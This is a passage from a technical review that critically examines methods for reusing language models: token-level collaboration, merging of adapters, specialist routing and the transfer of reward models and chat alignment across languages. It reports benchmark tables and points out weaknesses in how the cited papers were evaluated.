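Collab extends this approach to a pool of aligned models. The user supplies the models, a prompt, a target reward, a reference model and the penalty weight α. Chakraborty and colleagues then repeat these steps for every token:

1. Give all the models the prompt and the text so far.
2. Take ten candidate tokens from each model.
3. For each candidate, estimate its Q-value by letting the model it came from continue the text and scoring the result with the target reward. Subtract α times that model's divergence from the reference model.
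4. Keep the best candidate from each model.
5. Compare these and add the one with the highest value to the text.

Suppose α is 1. The best token from model A has a Q-value of 0.7, and A's divergence from the reference model is 0.2. The best token from model B has a Q-value of 0.6 and a divergence of 0.05. B's token wins by 0.55 to 0.50, even though A's would lead to a higher reward. If α were below two-thirds, A's token would win. All of a model's candidates get the same penalty at a given step, so the penalty affects only the choice between models. Collab always takes the token with the highest value, whereas Transfer Q∗ draws one at random.

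Step 3 assumes that whichever model supplies the token will also write the rest of the response, although Collab may switch at the very next token. The paper calls this a "crude proxy" for planning all the switches in advance, which would take far too much computation. *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the proxy fails. In a response of 300 tokens, each of the first 100 earns a point only if model 1 writes it, and each of the last 200 only if model 2 does. Model 1 would score 100 if it wrote the whole response, and model 2 would score 200, so Collab starts with model 2. The same comparison leads it to stay with model 2 throughout and score 200, although switching from model 1 to model 2 after the first 100 tokens would have scored 300.

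### What Collab's bound guarantees

Chakraborty and colleagues prove a limit on how far Collab's Q-value can fall below that of a model trained for the target reward. The bound is

gap ≤ min over j of [ δⱼ + α KL(πⱼ ‖ π_ref) ] + β KL(ρ∗ ‖ ρ_ref)

where δⱼ is the largest difference, over all possible completions, between the target reward and the hidden reward to which model j was aligned. In words, Collab does well if at least one model in the pool was aligned to something close to what the user wants and has not moved far from the reference model. The last term depends on how far the ideal model itself, ρ∗, is from the reference. The proof adds δⱼ twice while the theorem includes it only once, so the limit should probably be looser than stated, though it still depends on the same things.

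The bound is little practical help in choosing models. The rewards are hidden, so the user can't calculate δⱼ, and one odd completion on which the two rewards disagree is enough to make δⱼ large. The bound also doesn't show that combining models is better than using one. It has the same form for a single model, and for a larger pool it is the lowest of the single-model values. The one advantage of a pool is that the nearest model may change from token to token.

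### Collab's results

Chakraborty and colleagues tested Collab in seven set-ups, each with two public chat models of about 7 billion parameters. Four used prompts from Berkeley Nectar, a collection of questions and conversations, and three used HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless behaviour. A reward model based on Mistral 7B supplied the target reward. For each set-up, the team drew 300 prompts and asked GPT-4 to rate pairs of responses for qualities such as relevance and accuracy. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that Collab won or tied against each model alone, using Transfer Q∗, and against "best of N", which generates several whole responses and keeps the one with the highest target reward.

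| Prompts | Models | First model | Second model | Best of N |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nectar | Zephyr α, Starling | 70.8 | 67.4 | 68.5 |
| Nectar | Zephyr α, Zephyr β | 71.9 | 63.6 | 69.2 |
| Nectar | Zephyr-Qwen2, Dolphin-Qwen2 | 69.4 | 55.1 | 61.2 |
| Nectar | Dolphin-Mistral, Starling | 60.0 | 65.0 | 66.3 |
| HH-RLHF | Zephyr α, Starling | 57.1 | 58.7 | 50.0 |
| HH-RLHF | Dolphin-Mistral, Starling | 64.3 | 61.1 | 73.8 |
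| HH-RLHF | Zephyr-Qwen2, Dolphin-Qwen2 | 59.4 | 71.9 | 65.0 |

Counting ties in Collab's favour makes the lower figures hard to interpret. If two methods were equally good and tied 10% of the time, each would have a win-tie rate of 55%. With 300 prompts, chance could also shift the rate by about six points in either direction. Several of the percentages don't correspond to a whole number out of 300, so some judgements are presumably missing. The results above 65% are reasonable evidence that GPT-4 prefers Collab's responses, but those between 50% and 60% are weak evidence.

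The paper also reports that Collab's average target reward was up to 1.56 times that of the best earlier method. This is weaker evidence, because the same reward model chose the tokens and scored the finished responses, so Collab would naturally score well on it. GPT-4's ratings are more independent, but the team had no human judges.

In a separate experiment, switching between two different kinds of model gave a clearly higher reward than switching between two similar ones, and the reward rose as the team added more diverse models. This makes sense, since similar models mostly suggest the same tokens. However, the result fits poorly with the second row of the table, where Collab did about as well with Zephyr α and Zephyr β, successive versions of the same chat model, as with any other pair.

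The responses printed in the paper also vary in quality. When asked how many eggs nine chickens lay in nine days if 1.5 chickens lay 1.5 eggs in 1.5 days, one model on its own gave 81, while Collab gave the correct answer, 54. But when asked what the digit 2 looks like, Collab incorrectly described it as a horizontal line with two vertical strokes.

The two models in each pair also descend from the same base model, either Mistral 7B or Qwen2 7B, so a user could have merged them into one model that needs a tiny fraction of the compute to run. The team did not test this.

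### The cost of looking ahead

With two models and ten candidates from each, Collab evaluates 20 possible tokens for every token it writes. If it completed the response for every candidate, a 200-token answer would require generating about 400,000 tokens, or about 2,000 for each token kept. According to Xiong and colleagues, Collab extends each candidate by only a few tokens. With ten extra tokens per candidate, it would still generate 200 tokens for each one kept, and the reward model would have to score unfinished text, which it was not trained to do.

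Chakraborty and colleagues give no figures for speed or cost, and they don't say how many responses the best-of-N baseline could choose from. Its results improve with every extra response. Completing every candidate in Collab would take as much computation as generating 2,000 whole answers and keeping the best. The comparison would be more informative if both methods used the same amount of computation.

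### FusionRoute

FusionRoute replaces this search with a trained router. At each token, the router chooses one specialist and adds its own scores to the specialist's:

log π_final(z) = log π_router(z) + log π_specialist(z) + constant

As in the example with three tokens, this multiplies the two sets of probabilities, so the router can raise the probability of a token that the specialist scored too low or reduce that of one it scored too high. Only the layer that chooses the specialist is small, although Xiong and colleagues call the router lightweight. The rest of the router is a complete language model as large as each specialist. Generating a token therefore takes about twice as much computation as running one specialist, which is still far less than Collab needs. All the specialists also have to stay in memory or load quickly.

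The team trained the router in two phases. In the first, the router learned to write and to choose between specialists from 200,000 examples of good responses. The team trained the choice only at positions where the specialists' most likely tokens differed, because most punctuation and common words are the same whichever specialist writes them. In the second phase, the router learned to correct the specialists from 100,000 pairs of better and worse responses, using a variant of DPO. The size of each update is proportional to σ(−(a + b)), where b measures how strongly the specialist already favours the better response and a measures how far the router has learned to favour it. At the start a is 0, so the update is proportional to 0.05 if b is 3 and to 0.95 if b is −3, which means the router learns mostly from the specialists' mistakes. Preference pairs can disrupt the router's ability to choose,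 so the team left the choosing layer out of these updates and mixed in another 100,000 ordinary examples.

### The argument against selection alone

Xiong and colleagues argue that a system can't rely on choosing between specialists, however well it chooses. If all of the clinic's models rank an English word highest where the answer needs a Portuguese one, choosing between them won't help. Selection works if, for any text that might arise, at least one specialist offers a nearly optimal next token. If the loss at each token is at most Δ, the loss over T tokens is at most TΔ. But three or four specialists are unlikely to cover every possible text.

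Their theorem concerns a less obvious problem, that a router may have no way to find the sequence of choices that produces an excellent response, even if one exists. Imagine three specialists and a response of 20 tokens. There are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, ways to assign the first ten tokens to specialists. Suppose only one of these leads to text that the specialists can finish well. Suppose too that the router knows, for every possible next token, how much reward a perfect writer could still earn. This doesn't help, because a perfect writer could finish any of the 59,049 beginnings well, so they all look equally good. The router will almost certainly choose a wrong one and lose about half of the reward.

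This is a worst case, built to show that no guarantee is possible. Ordinary text may rarely be like this, since most beginnings have many acceptable continuations. The corresponding guarantee for FusionRoute is also weaker than it seems, because it assumes that the combined probabilities are already close to an ideal model's, which is what the training is supposed to achieve. The argument for letting the router correct the specialists therefore depends mainly on the experiments.

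### FusionRoute's results

Xiong and colleagues used models specialised in mathematics, code and following instructions, from the Llama 3 family (8 billion parameters) and the Gemma 2 family (2 billion). They tested every method on two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH-500), two sets of programming problems (HumanEval and MBPP) and IFEval, which checks whether a response follows exact instructions. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

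| Method | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best single specialist on average | 51.2 | 39.8 |
| DARE | 36.8 | 22.4 |
| Task arithmetic | 42.4 | 26.8 |
| Best whole response, chosen by a reward model | 46.6 | 40.8 |
| Collab | 50.2 | 36.0 |
| One model fine-tuned on the router's data | 53.6 | 39.4 |
| FusionRoute, selection only | 52.2 | 38.4 |
| FusionRoute | 56.6 | 42.6 |

Selection alone did not beat simple fine-tuning with either family. Adding the router's corrections raised the average by more than four points in both, which supports the claim that selection is not enough. FusionRoute beat a single model fine-tuned on the same data by about three points, using roughly twice the computation per token. This comparison is the fairest measure of what the specialists contribute.

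The merging results are probably worse than they had to be, because the team ran both methods with a coefficient of 1, which also caused large losses in the experiments of Aharon and colleagues. Collab scored below the best single specialist in both families. Its general-purpose reward model was trained on people's preferences, which may be a poor guide to whether a program runs or a calculation is correct. The result is not a fully independent check on Collab, since Furong Huang co-wrote both papers.

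FusionRoute scored below the relevant specialist in seven of ten cases, mostly by one to five points, and above it in two, although Xiong and colleagues state that it matches or exceeds the specialists on their own subjects. Sending every test to the specialist in its subject would give averages of 57.8 for Llama 3 and 44.6 for Gemma 2, both higher than FusionRoute's. A router that recognised the subject of each query and passed the whole query to one specialist might therefore do as well or better with less computation, but they did not test one. Switching at every token should help more with queries that need several skills, such as a request to calculate a bill and explain it politely in Portuguese, but the five benchmarks mostly test one skill at a time.

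GPT-4o also preferred FusionRoute's responses to the fine-tuned model's by a wide margin on 500 more general prompts, with both model families. These prompts came from the same dataset as most of the router's training examples, and the five benchmarks cover the subjects the specialists were made for. Neither test shows how FusionRoute would handle a task new to both the router and the specialists.

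## How well reused models perform on tasks they were not made for

A user with enough labelled examples to tune a merge could instead use them to train an adapter for the target task, so adaptive merging is worthwhile only if it outperforms that adapter. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers have often omitted this comparison.

### LoraHub in 2023

In *LoraHub*, an early paper, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained adapters for FLAN-T5-large on nearly 200 Flan tasks. For each run, they drew 20 adapters at random and tuned one coefficient for each, using five examples of the target task. The targets were the 27 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems that were difficult for language models at the time.

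| Method | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Prompt without examples | 27.0 |
| Best single adapter from the pool | 31.7 |
| LoraHub | 34.7 |
| Prompt with the five examples | 37.3 |
| Target-task adapter | 37.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 42.1 |

LoraHub beat the base model by almost eight points but scored three points less than an adapter trained on the same five examples. Huang and colleagues acknowledged this and presented LoraHub as an option that uses fewer resources. Tuning the coefficients took about 5 GB of memory, compared with 34 GB for training an adapter. Putting five examples in the prompt lengthened it from 112 tokens to 598, and the longer prompt has to be processed for every query.

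Three tasks account for about 70% of LoraHub's gain over the base model. The base model scored 0, 0 and 6.7 on these, far below chance for multiple-choice questions, so it presumably didn't answer in the expected form. On the other 24 tasks, LoraHub gained only about 2.5 points on average. It also failed when the target was unlike anything in the pool. On a task about closing brackets in the right order, LoraHub scored 1.0, while the target-task adapter, trained on five examples, scored 22.2.

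### A test with 958 public adapters

Huang's team had trained every adapter in its pool. Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether adaptive merging works with adapters that people have published, so they collected 958 for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct from the Hugging Face Hub. At least half of the contributors had uploaded only one adapter, while one had uploaded 99. The adapters' ranks ranged from 4 to 512, and some adapters changed every type of weight matrix while others changed only one or two.

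The 62 target tasks included school mathematics, science exams, natural language inference in six languages, and classifying tweets and cryptocurrency news. For each task, the team used the same 100 labelled examples to tune the adaptive methods and to train a target-task adapter.

They tested existing methods and one of their own, which they designed by trying many combinations of settings. Their method picks the 30 adapters that score best on the target task's examples, then uses gradient descent to tune a separate coefficient for each adapter in each weight matrix. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with seven such matrices each, so there are up to 6,720 coefficients. LoraHub would have 30, one per adapter, and the rank-64 target-task adapter has about 168 million trainable numbers.

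The table gives average accuracy in percent, with and without the target-task adapter among the models to be merged.

| Method | Without target-task adapter | With target-task adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TIES, 30 adapters | 46.7 | 46.6 |
| Arrow, 30 adapters | 47.1 | 61.3 |
| TSV-Merge, 30 adapters | 48.8 | 52.2 |
| Simple average, all adapters | 49.5 | 49.6 |
| Simple average, 30 adapters | 49.6 | 53.6 |
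| LoraHub | 56.3 | 66.3 |
| AdaMerging | 65.2 | 66.9 |
| Liu and colleagues' method | 65.2 | 67.5 |
| π-Tuning | 66.8 | 66.8 |

A prompt alone scored 46.7%, and the target-task adapter on its own scored 65.7%.

The gain is at most three points in the first five rows, which exclude the target-task adapter. This is roughly what a user with no labelled examples could expect. Choosing the 30 adapters by their scores on the target task, which requires labelled examples, raised the simple average from 49.6% to 54.3% and Arrow from 47.1% to 56.4%.

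Tuning the coefficients made a much bigger difference. With public adapters alone, the team's own method came within half a point of the target-task adapter. LoraHub probably scored lower because it has only one coefficient per adapter. Replacing LoraHub's gradient-free optimiser with gradient descent on 20 of the tasks, while keeping one coefficient per adapter, raised accuracy only from 59.0% to 60.7%.

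π-Tuning was the only method to beat the target-task adapter without having it in the pool. However, it doesn't rely on the pool alone, since it trains its own adapter and adjusts the public ones too.

The best result, 67.5%, is 1.8 points above the target-task adapter's score. This is a small gain for the work involved, because the team tested all 958 adapters on each task's 100 examples, or 95,800 answers per task, before it tuned anything. The study's prompting baseline contains no examples, so the study does not test prompting with examples, which takes less computation. In the LoraHub experiment, putting examples in the prompt worked almost as well as training on them.

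Some public adapters were useful when used one at a time, with only their strength in each matrix tuned. On several tasks, the best adapters improved on the base model by more than 5% in relative terms, but few were clearly better than the target-task adapter. For some tasks, no adapter in the pool gave a notable improvement.

### Merging with random adapters

The gain of 1.8 points might come from knowledge in the public adapters or from the merging procedure itself. To find out, Liu and colleagues replaced the numbers in each public adapter with random ones of about the same size and left the target-task adapter unchanged. Random adapters have learned nothing, so any improvement that remains must come from something other than the public adapters' training.

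Merging with 30 random adapters gave 67.2%, so at most 0.3 of the 1.8 points seem to depend on what the public adapters had learned. The result was similar with 5, 10 and 20 adapters. Picking public adapters at random also worked about as well as picking those with the best scores, as long as the merge included the target-task adapter. The tuned coefficients help explain this, since they gave the target-task adapter by far the largest share of the total weight and left the others with little influence.

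Liu and colleagues suggest that merging acts as regularisation, meaning that it discourages a model from fitting accidental features of its training examples. An adapter with 168 million adjustable numbers can easily fit such features when it has only 80 training examples. If most of the clinic's questions about late payment happened to come from patients in Porto, an adapter might treat any mention of Porto as a sign of late payment. Mixing in other adapters and retuning the strength of each could weaken this false association.

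To test whether merging acts as regularisation, the team trained target-task adapters with standard forms of it. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, gave 65.5% to 65.9%. Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, gave 64.7% and 65.7%. Smaller batches made the results worse. All of these results were at least 1.3 points below the 67.2% from merging, so if merging does act as regularisation, it is more effective than the usual kinds. The tuning also rescales each matrix of the target-task adapter, which could explain the gain if it corrects matrices that training had made too strong or too weak. The merges with random adapters can't separate these explanations, because they all rescale the target-task adapter too.

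When the merge did not include a target-task adapter, public adapters chosen for their scores clearly beat public adapters chosen at random, so what they had learned did matter. The random control therefore doesn't show that public adapters are useless, but the target-task adapter provides much the same help more effectively.

### When positive transfer did occur

Earlier studies had reported substantial gains from adaptive merging. To find out why, Liu and colleagues replaced the public pool with their own 62 target-task adapters. For each task, they merged its own adapter with the other tasks' adapters that scored best on its examples. Merging these "in-house" adapters consistently gave better results than merging public ones, and the results improved slightly as the number of merged adapters rose from 5 to 30. Random adapters did not produce the same gain, so this was positive transfer.

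Many of the 62 tasks are closely related. Six are the same natural language inference task in English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai, several are sets of school mathematics problems, and two are different levels of one science exam. An adapter for the French inference task has learned nearly everything needed for the Spanish one.

A further experiment still merged ten adapters but excluded the 5, 10, 15 or 20 most helpful ones from other tasks. Performance fell with each exclusion until it nearly matched that of random adapters, even though about 40 of the 61 adapters from other tasks were still available. The benefit therefore came from adapters for a few closely related tasks, which adapters for less similar tasks could not replace.

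Liu and colleagues also consider a second explanation for the weak results with public adapters, that different training settings make them incompatible with the target-task adapter. But the in-house adapters all had the same rank and training settings, and the less relevant ones still helped no more than random numbers, so matching settings are not enough. Mismatched settings may still have done some harm in the public pool, and so may adapters made for the wrong base model, which Aharon and colleagues found to be common.

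An adapter that answers billing questions in Spanish would be a promising component for the clinic. A general medical adapter is less likely to add anything once the clinic has trained a model on its own conversations. A pool of 958 adapters may be too small to contain a close match for most tasks, or it may contain matches that current selection methods miss.

### Another base model, and only ten examples

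Liu and colleagues repeated the main experiment with Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 1,956 public adapters. A prompt alone scored 57.8%, and the target-task adapter scored 66.8%. Their method scored 65.7% without that adapter and 68.1% with it. Random adapters again did about as well as public ones when the merge included the target-task adapter.

The other methods were less reliable than on Llama. With the target-task adapter included, AdaMerging scored 63.9% and LoraHub 63.6%, so a user would have done better without the public adapters. π-Tuning fell to about 25%. Its adapters were selected by their weights alone, which favoured those that make large changes to the model. Their average size was more than twice that of adapters chosen in other ways, and they probably interfered with one another.

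A smaller number of examples was more favourable to reuse. With ten examples per task instead of a hundred, the results were as follows.

| Method | Without target-task adapter | With target-task adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| π-Tuning | 54.6 | 54.9 |
| AdaMerging | 55.8 | 55.7 |
| Liu and colleagues' method | 57.8 | 56.6 |
| LoraHub | 51.7 | 58.7 |

The target-task adapter alone scored 54.6%. The team's method beat it by 3.2 points using only public adapters, and LoraHub beat it by 4.1 points when the merge included that adapter. Public adapters also did better than random ones here, which suggests some of what they had learned was useful. Fitting only 30 coefficients may have protected LoraHub from overfitting to so few examples.

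The study's 57.8% score for prompting in this test looks like a copying error, because Llama scored 46.7% with a prompt in the main experiment and 57.8% is exactly Qwen's score. If the figure is correct, training on ten examples usually made the model worse. If it is a copying error, every method still improved on the base model by at least five points.

The target-task adapter may also have been weaker than necessary, because the team trained it for 100 steps without setting any examples aside to decide when to stop. Ten examples would fit in most prompts, but the study does not test prompting with them. The clinic's forty conversations fall between the two budgets. The clinic could reasonably try a merge, but it should compare the result with an adapter trained on the same conversations and with a prompt that contains some of them.

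### What other tests leave out

Several other recent papers test merged models on unseen tasks, but most of them help only with choosing between merging methods, not with deciding whether to merge at all. For example, *To See a World in a Spark of Neuron* and *Superpose Task-specific Features for Model Merging*, both from 2025, use almost the same set-up. Each merges versions of Google's T5 fine-tuned on seven datasets and tests the result on six others, which involve answering questions, completing sentences and telling apart the meanings of a word. The first reports gains of 0.7% and 0.5% over the strongest earlier merging method, for two sizes of T5, and the second reports a gain of 0.9%.

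*EvoGM* (2026) searches for good merges with an evolutionary method. It uses a wider set of baselines for unseen tasks, including the base model, the best single specialist and a model trained on many tasks at once, but not a model trained on the target task.

*SCALE-LoRA* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) uses LoraHub's setting, with FLAN-T5-large, BIG-Bench Hard and 97 adapters. Zhou and Zhang argue that finding relevant adapters is not enough, because two relevant adapters may change the weights in incompatible ways. They describe the gain from their improved merging step only as "directional", a more cautious claim than most papers in this area make.

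Other studies do compare reuse with adapters made for the task. *Task-Aware LoRA Adapter Composition via Similarity Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) reports that merging adapters according to the training examples most similar to a query often matches or beats the task's own adapter. But its database contains training examples from 22 datasets, so the examples most similar to a query from one of those datasets will often come from the same dataset, and the task is then not really new. When Dhasade and colleagues removed the query's own task, LORAUTER reached 88.4% of the task's own adapter's score on Llama 2 7B.

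A task's own adapter is usually trained on far more than a handful of examples, so comparing a reused model with it shows how much performance a user loses by not having that data. Testing whether a user with a few examples should merge existing adapters or train a new one requires a different comparison, in which both methods use the same examples, as in the experiments with LoraHub and the 958 public adapters.

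### When each adapter has half of the answer

Some new tasks need knowledge from two components at once. To explain a charge, the clinic's system might need the name of a treatment from its medical model and the refund rule for that treatment from its customer-service model. Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested whether combined adapters can connect knowledge in this way.

Researchers trained one adapter on facts about who is married to whom and another on where those spouses live, then asked where a given person's spouse lives. They made up the facts so the base models could not already know the answers. When the two adapters were combined by averaging or by Arrow, accuracy stayed below 10% for models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't solve the problem. Adding a third adapter trained on the two-step questions themselves helped,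 though not reliably in small models or with unfamiliar names.

Their theoretical explanation uses a network with a single layer. Suppose a is the pattern of activity that a prompt produces in the network, and an adapter has to change the answer from "old" to "new". The smallest change to the weights that does this is

ΔW = (new − old) aᵀ / |a|²

where "new" and "old" stand for the output vectors of the two answers. If a different prompt produces the pattern b, the adapter shifts the output by (a · b / |a|²)(new − old). The adapter's effect on a prompt therefore depends on how closely that prompt resembles the one it was trained on.

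Suppose Zint is married to Frosk, who lives in London. The question "Where does Zint's spouse live?" partly resembles both the marriage question about Zint and the residence question about Frosk. If the overlaps are 0.5 and 0.4, one adapter pushes the output halfway towards "Frosk" and the other pushes it 0.4 of the way towards "London", so the result is a mixture of the two answers. The network does not first find Frosk and then look up where Frosk lives. A deeper network could in principle do this, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

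Changing the adapters' training data did work. Chen and colleagues added other marriage and residence facts to both training sets, along with two-step questions about them and written-out reasoning. Accuracy rose to between 73.5% and 95.1%, depending on the model. It was at most 11.8% without the written-out reasoning, and at most 35.3% when only one of the two adapters was trained with the additions. Accuracy was still between 43.1% and 92.2% when each adapter's worked examples paired its own relation with a different one, such as where a spouse studied, instead of with the other adapter's relation. So the adapters' training data needs to include the form of reasoning that the new task requires. People who download adapters can add this only by training them further.

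The team also tried school mathematics. They trained one adapter on ordinary problems and another on problems with an extra clause, then tested the combination on problems with two extra clauses. Averaging the adapters raised the accuracy of a small general-purpose Qwen model from 5% to 10%. But it lowered the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from 68% to 34%, and Arrow lowered it to 27%. The mathematics model was designed to solve problems with Python code, but the adapters had learned from solutions in plain words, so they may have suppressed its better method. Training the adapters on solutions with reusable code reduced the damage, but in that test the mathematics model still scored 40% with the best combination and 47% alone.

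### KALAVAI and the benefit of different specialists

In *KALAVAI*, Kumaresan (2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that combining specialists helps more the further they have moved from their base model. In the main experiment, he trained three separate full copies of an early version of Pythia-410M, a small research model, one each on Python code, science questions and fiction. He then trained a small router for 500 steps on a mixture of all three. The combined model runs every specialist on each token and mixes their scores, giving nearly all the weight to one specialist.

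The table gives the loss on new text from each domain, where lower is better.

| Model | Code | Science | Fiction | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 2.087 | 2.892 | 2.974 | 2.651 |
| Code specialist | 1.879 | 2.909 | 2.977 | 2.588 |
| Science specialist | 2.174 | 2.557 | 3.061 | 2.597 |
| Fiction specialist | 2.102 | 2.890 | 2.219 | 2.404 |
| One model trained on all three | 1.964 | 2.639 | 2.083 | 2.229 |
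| Combined model | 1.879 | 2.557 | 2.219 | 2.218 |

The combined model's average loss is 7.7% lower than that of the best single specialist, the one for fiction. Across six experiments with different models and domains, Kumaresan fits the formula

gain = 0.82 × divergence − 2.72

with both quantities in percent. Divergence here means how far a specialist's loss on its own domain has fallen below the base model's, averaged over the specialists. For a divergence of 15%, the formula predicts a gain of 9.6%.

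The relationship follows largely from the design of the test. The router recognises each domain almost perfectly, so the combined model matches the right specialist on each one. The single specialist it is compared with is also tested on two domains it never trained on, so the combined model's advantage grows as each specialist improves on its own domain. Training one model on all the data removes most of this advantage. That model's average loss is only 0.5% higher than the combined model's, and it uses about a third of the computation per token. The combined approach is therefore most useful when the owners of the data can't pool it.

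Six points are also too few for precise predictions. The 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from 0.35 to 1.28. In a later test with 20 specialists, ten for languages and ten for subjects, the formula predicted a gain of 10.1%, but the actual gain was 16.7%.

The largest improvements came where the base model was weakest. A Yoruba specialist reduced perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, from 41.9 to 7.7. The combined model matched this in two of three runs, but in the other the router sent Yoruba text to the Tamil specialist. Better-trained base models left less room for improvement, and the gain fell from 8.75% with an early pretraining checkpoint of Pythia-1B to 0.4% with the fully pretrained model. Lower loss did not clearly improve accuracy on standard tests. The average fell from 50.6% to 49.6% with the 1B model and rose from 51.6%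 to 52.2% with a 6.9B model, but both differences could be due to chance.

In this experiment, low-rank adapters at rank 64 made the model about 20% worse on the domains they were trained on, and combining them gave a result 13.9% worse than the best single adapter. Kumaresan concludes that adapters don't diverge enough for the method to work. But adapters normally improve a model on their training domain, so unsuitable training settings seem a more likely cause.

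These results are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues because the tests measure different things. Every domain in the KALAVAI test has its own specialist, so specialists that have learned very different things cover more of the test between them. A new task has no specialist of its own, so performance depends on how close the existing ones are to the target. The loss table provides a small test of this, since it also scores each specialist on the other two domains. In five of these six cases, the specialist did worse than the base model. In the sixth, the fiction specialist did better on science, by less than 0.1%.

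## Moving a skill or alignment to another language or base model

A component can suit the task but be built for the wrong language or for a base model that the user no longer runs. Its makers often did not plan for either to change. Changing the language is usually easier, because a multilingual model handles many languages with one set of weights, whereas separately pretrained base models share no weights.

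### Reusing a reward model across languages

Human comparisons of responses are expensive to collect, and most reward models are trained on comparisons in English. In reward-model transfer, a developer uses a reward model trained on preferences in one language to score responses in another, then uses those scores to align a model. This should work if an answer that is good in English would also be good in translation, and if the reward model can interpret text in both languages.

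Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, tested the idea on summarising and open-ended conversation. For summarising, they used human ratings in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. For conversation, they used comparisons in English, Spanish and Russian. They first fine-tuned a model on example responses in the target language, then used the reward model either for reinforcement learning or to pick the best of 64 responses.

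Human judges compared the aligned responses with the fine-tuned model's ordinary ones, but only in English and Spanish. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which they preferred the aligned version. The aligned summaries come from reinforcement learning, and the aligned conversational responses come from picking the best of 64 candidates.

| Language of the reward model | English summaries | Spanish summaries | English conversation | Spanish conversation |
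| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German | 64.4 | 64.2 | – | – |
| English | 61.4 | 65.9 | 67.6 | 52.0 |
| Spanish | 58.7 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 56.4 |
| Russian | 61.9 | 60.6 | – | – |
| Turkish | 63.3 | 64.9 | – | – |
| Vietnamese | 66.2 | 64.7 | – | – |

The judges saw about 250 pairs for each summary figure and 100 for each conversation figure, so chance could shift the summary figures by about six points and the conversation figures by about ten. Reward models from other languages clearly improved the summaries, but the English one had no clear effect on Spanish conversation. The differences between source languages are too small to rank them.

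Google's language model PaLM 2-L judged far more summaries. When the team picked the best of 64, the English reward model beat the target language's own reward model in all five other languages, for example by 70.7 to 63.6 in Russian. Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model learns accidental preferences for certain words, which a model writing in the same language can exploit, while a model writing in another language rarely uses those words. But the English reward model also had more training data, with 14,031 ratings compared with at most 8,741 for any other language.

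The method still needs example responses in the target language. In a test on how-to articles, replacing these examples with machine translations from English lowered the win rate from 62.8 to 45.7 in German and from 47.4 to 37.1 in Turkish, but raised it in Russian and Vietnamese.

### Later tests of reward models

English reward models also did well in other languages in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024). Hong, Lee and colleagues trained one reward model on 86,000 English comparisons and others on machine translations of the same data into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. The English model picked the better of two responses more often in all four languages, by 2.6 to 6.0 points on average. However, it scored 11 to 14 points lower in Chinese chat. The results are a reason not to translate preference data, but they don't show that English data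 is better than comparisons collected from Chinese or Korean speakers.

Hong and colleagues then used the reward models to choose good and bad responses for DPO training of a Qwen2.5 model. In every language, training on the English reward model's choices worked at least as well as training on those of the target language's own reward model.

Reward models are nevertheless less accurate outside English. In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated a standard English test into 23 languages and found an average drop of more than 8% for dedicated reward models, compared with 3% for general language models prompted to act as judges. The drop depends heavily on the language. One reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 79.4 in Portuguese but 64.0 in Hebrew. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) reports that reward models trained in English were right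 only 57% to 68% of the time on online forum questions translated into Korean, Thai and Chinese. Newer reward models do better, and *CroCo* (2026) reports that one based on Qwen3 8B outperforms those Gureja and colleagues tested.

A developer may not need a separate reward model. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) derives the reward from an English-aligned model by comparing the probability of a response before and after alignment, as Transfer Q∗ does. With GPT-4o as the judge, this reward ranked responses in other languages more accurately on average than a reward model trained on real multilingual comparisons. Translating the responses into English before scoring them was unreliable.

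All of these accuracy figures come from comparing two responses in the same language, so they would not change if a reward model added a constant to every score in that language. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) looked for such shifts by scoring the same responses in 23 languages. Reward models gave higher scores in languages with less text on the web, and English scored lowest. On a safety test, one reward model picked the better response in 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs. Yet with a single cut-off score for both languages, it accepted 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

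The shift is harmless when a system chooses between Portuguese answers to one question, but it becomes a problem when the candidates are in different languages, as they might be if Collab switched between the clinic's medical model and its Portuguese model. The shift also causes a safety filter with one cut-off to let more harmful text through in some languages than in others.

Automatic checks can replace the reward model when a task has definite answers. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to nine base models on reasoning problems in several languages. Much of the gain from training in one language carried over to the others, but Swahili and Telugu benefited more from their own training data.

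### The chat vector

Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, moved the results of alignment training into another language without a reward model. They continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. This gave them a model that knew more Chinese but could not follow instructions. They then subtracted the weights of Llama 2 from those of Meta's chat version and added the difference, the chat vector, to the Chinese model:

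θ_new = θ_Chinese + (θ_chat − θ_base)

Continued pretraining also started from Llama 2, so θ_Chinese is θ_base plus a task vector for Chinese, τ_Chinese. Adding τ_chat gives θ_base + τ_Chinese + τ_chat, which is naive merging of a language and chat abilities.

The team tested the chat vector on this model and on Chinese-LLaMA, a public model. They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning, which for their own model used about 80,000 Chinese examples written by GPT-4. GPT-4 scored answers to 80 general questions on a scale up to 10. GPT-3.5 judged whether replies to 1,400 safety prompts were unsafe. The unsafe rates below are averages over seven categories, such as insults and crime.

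| Model and training | Answer score | Unsafe replies | Safety replies in Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own model, fine-tuning | 6.13 | 21.4% | 99.9% |
| Own model, chat vector | 7.03 | 6.1% | 62.6% |
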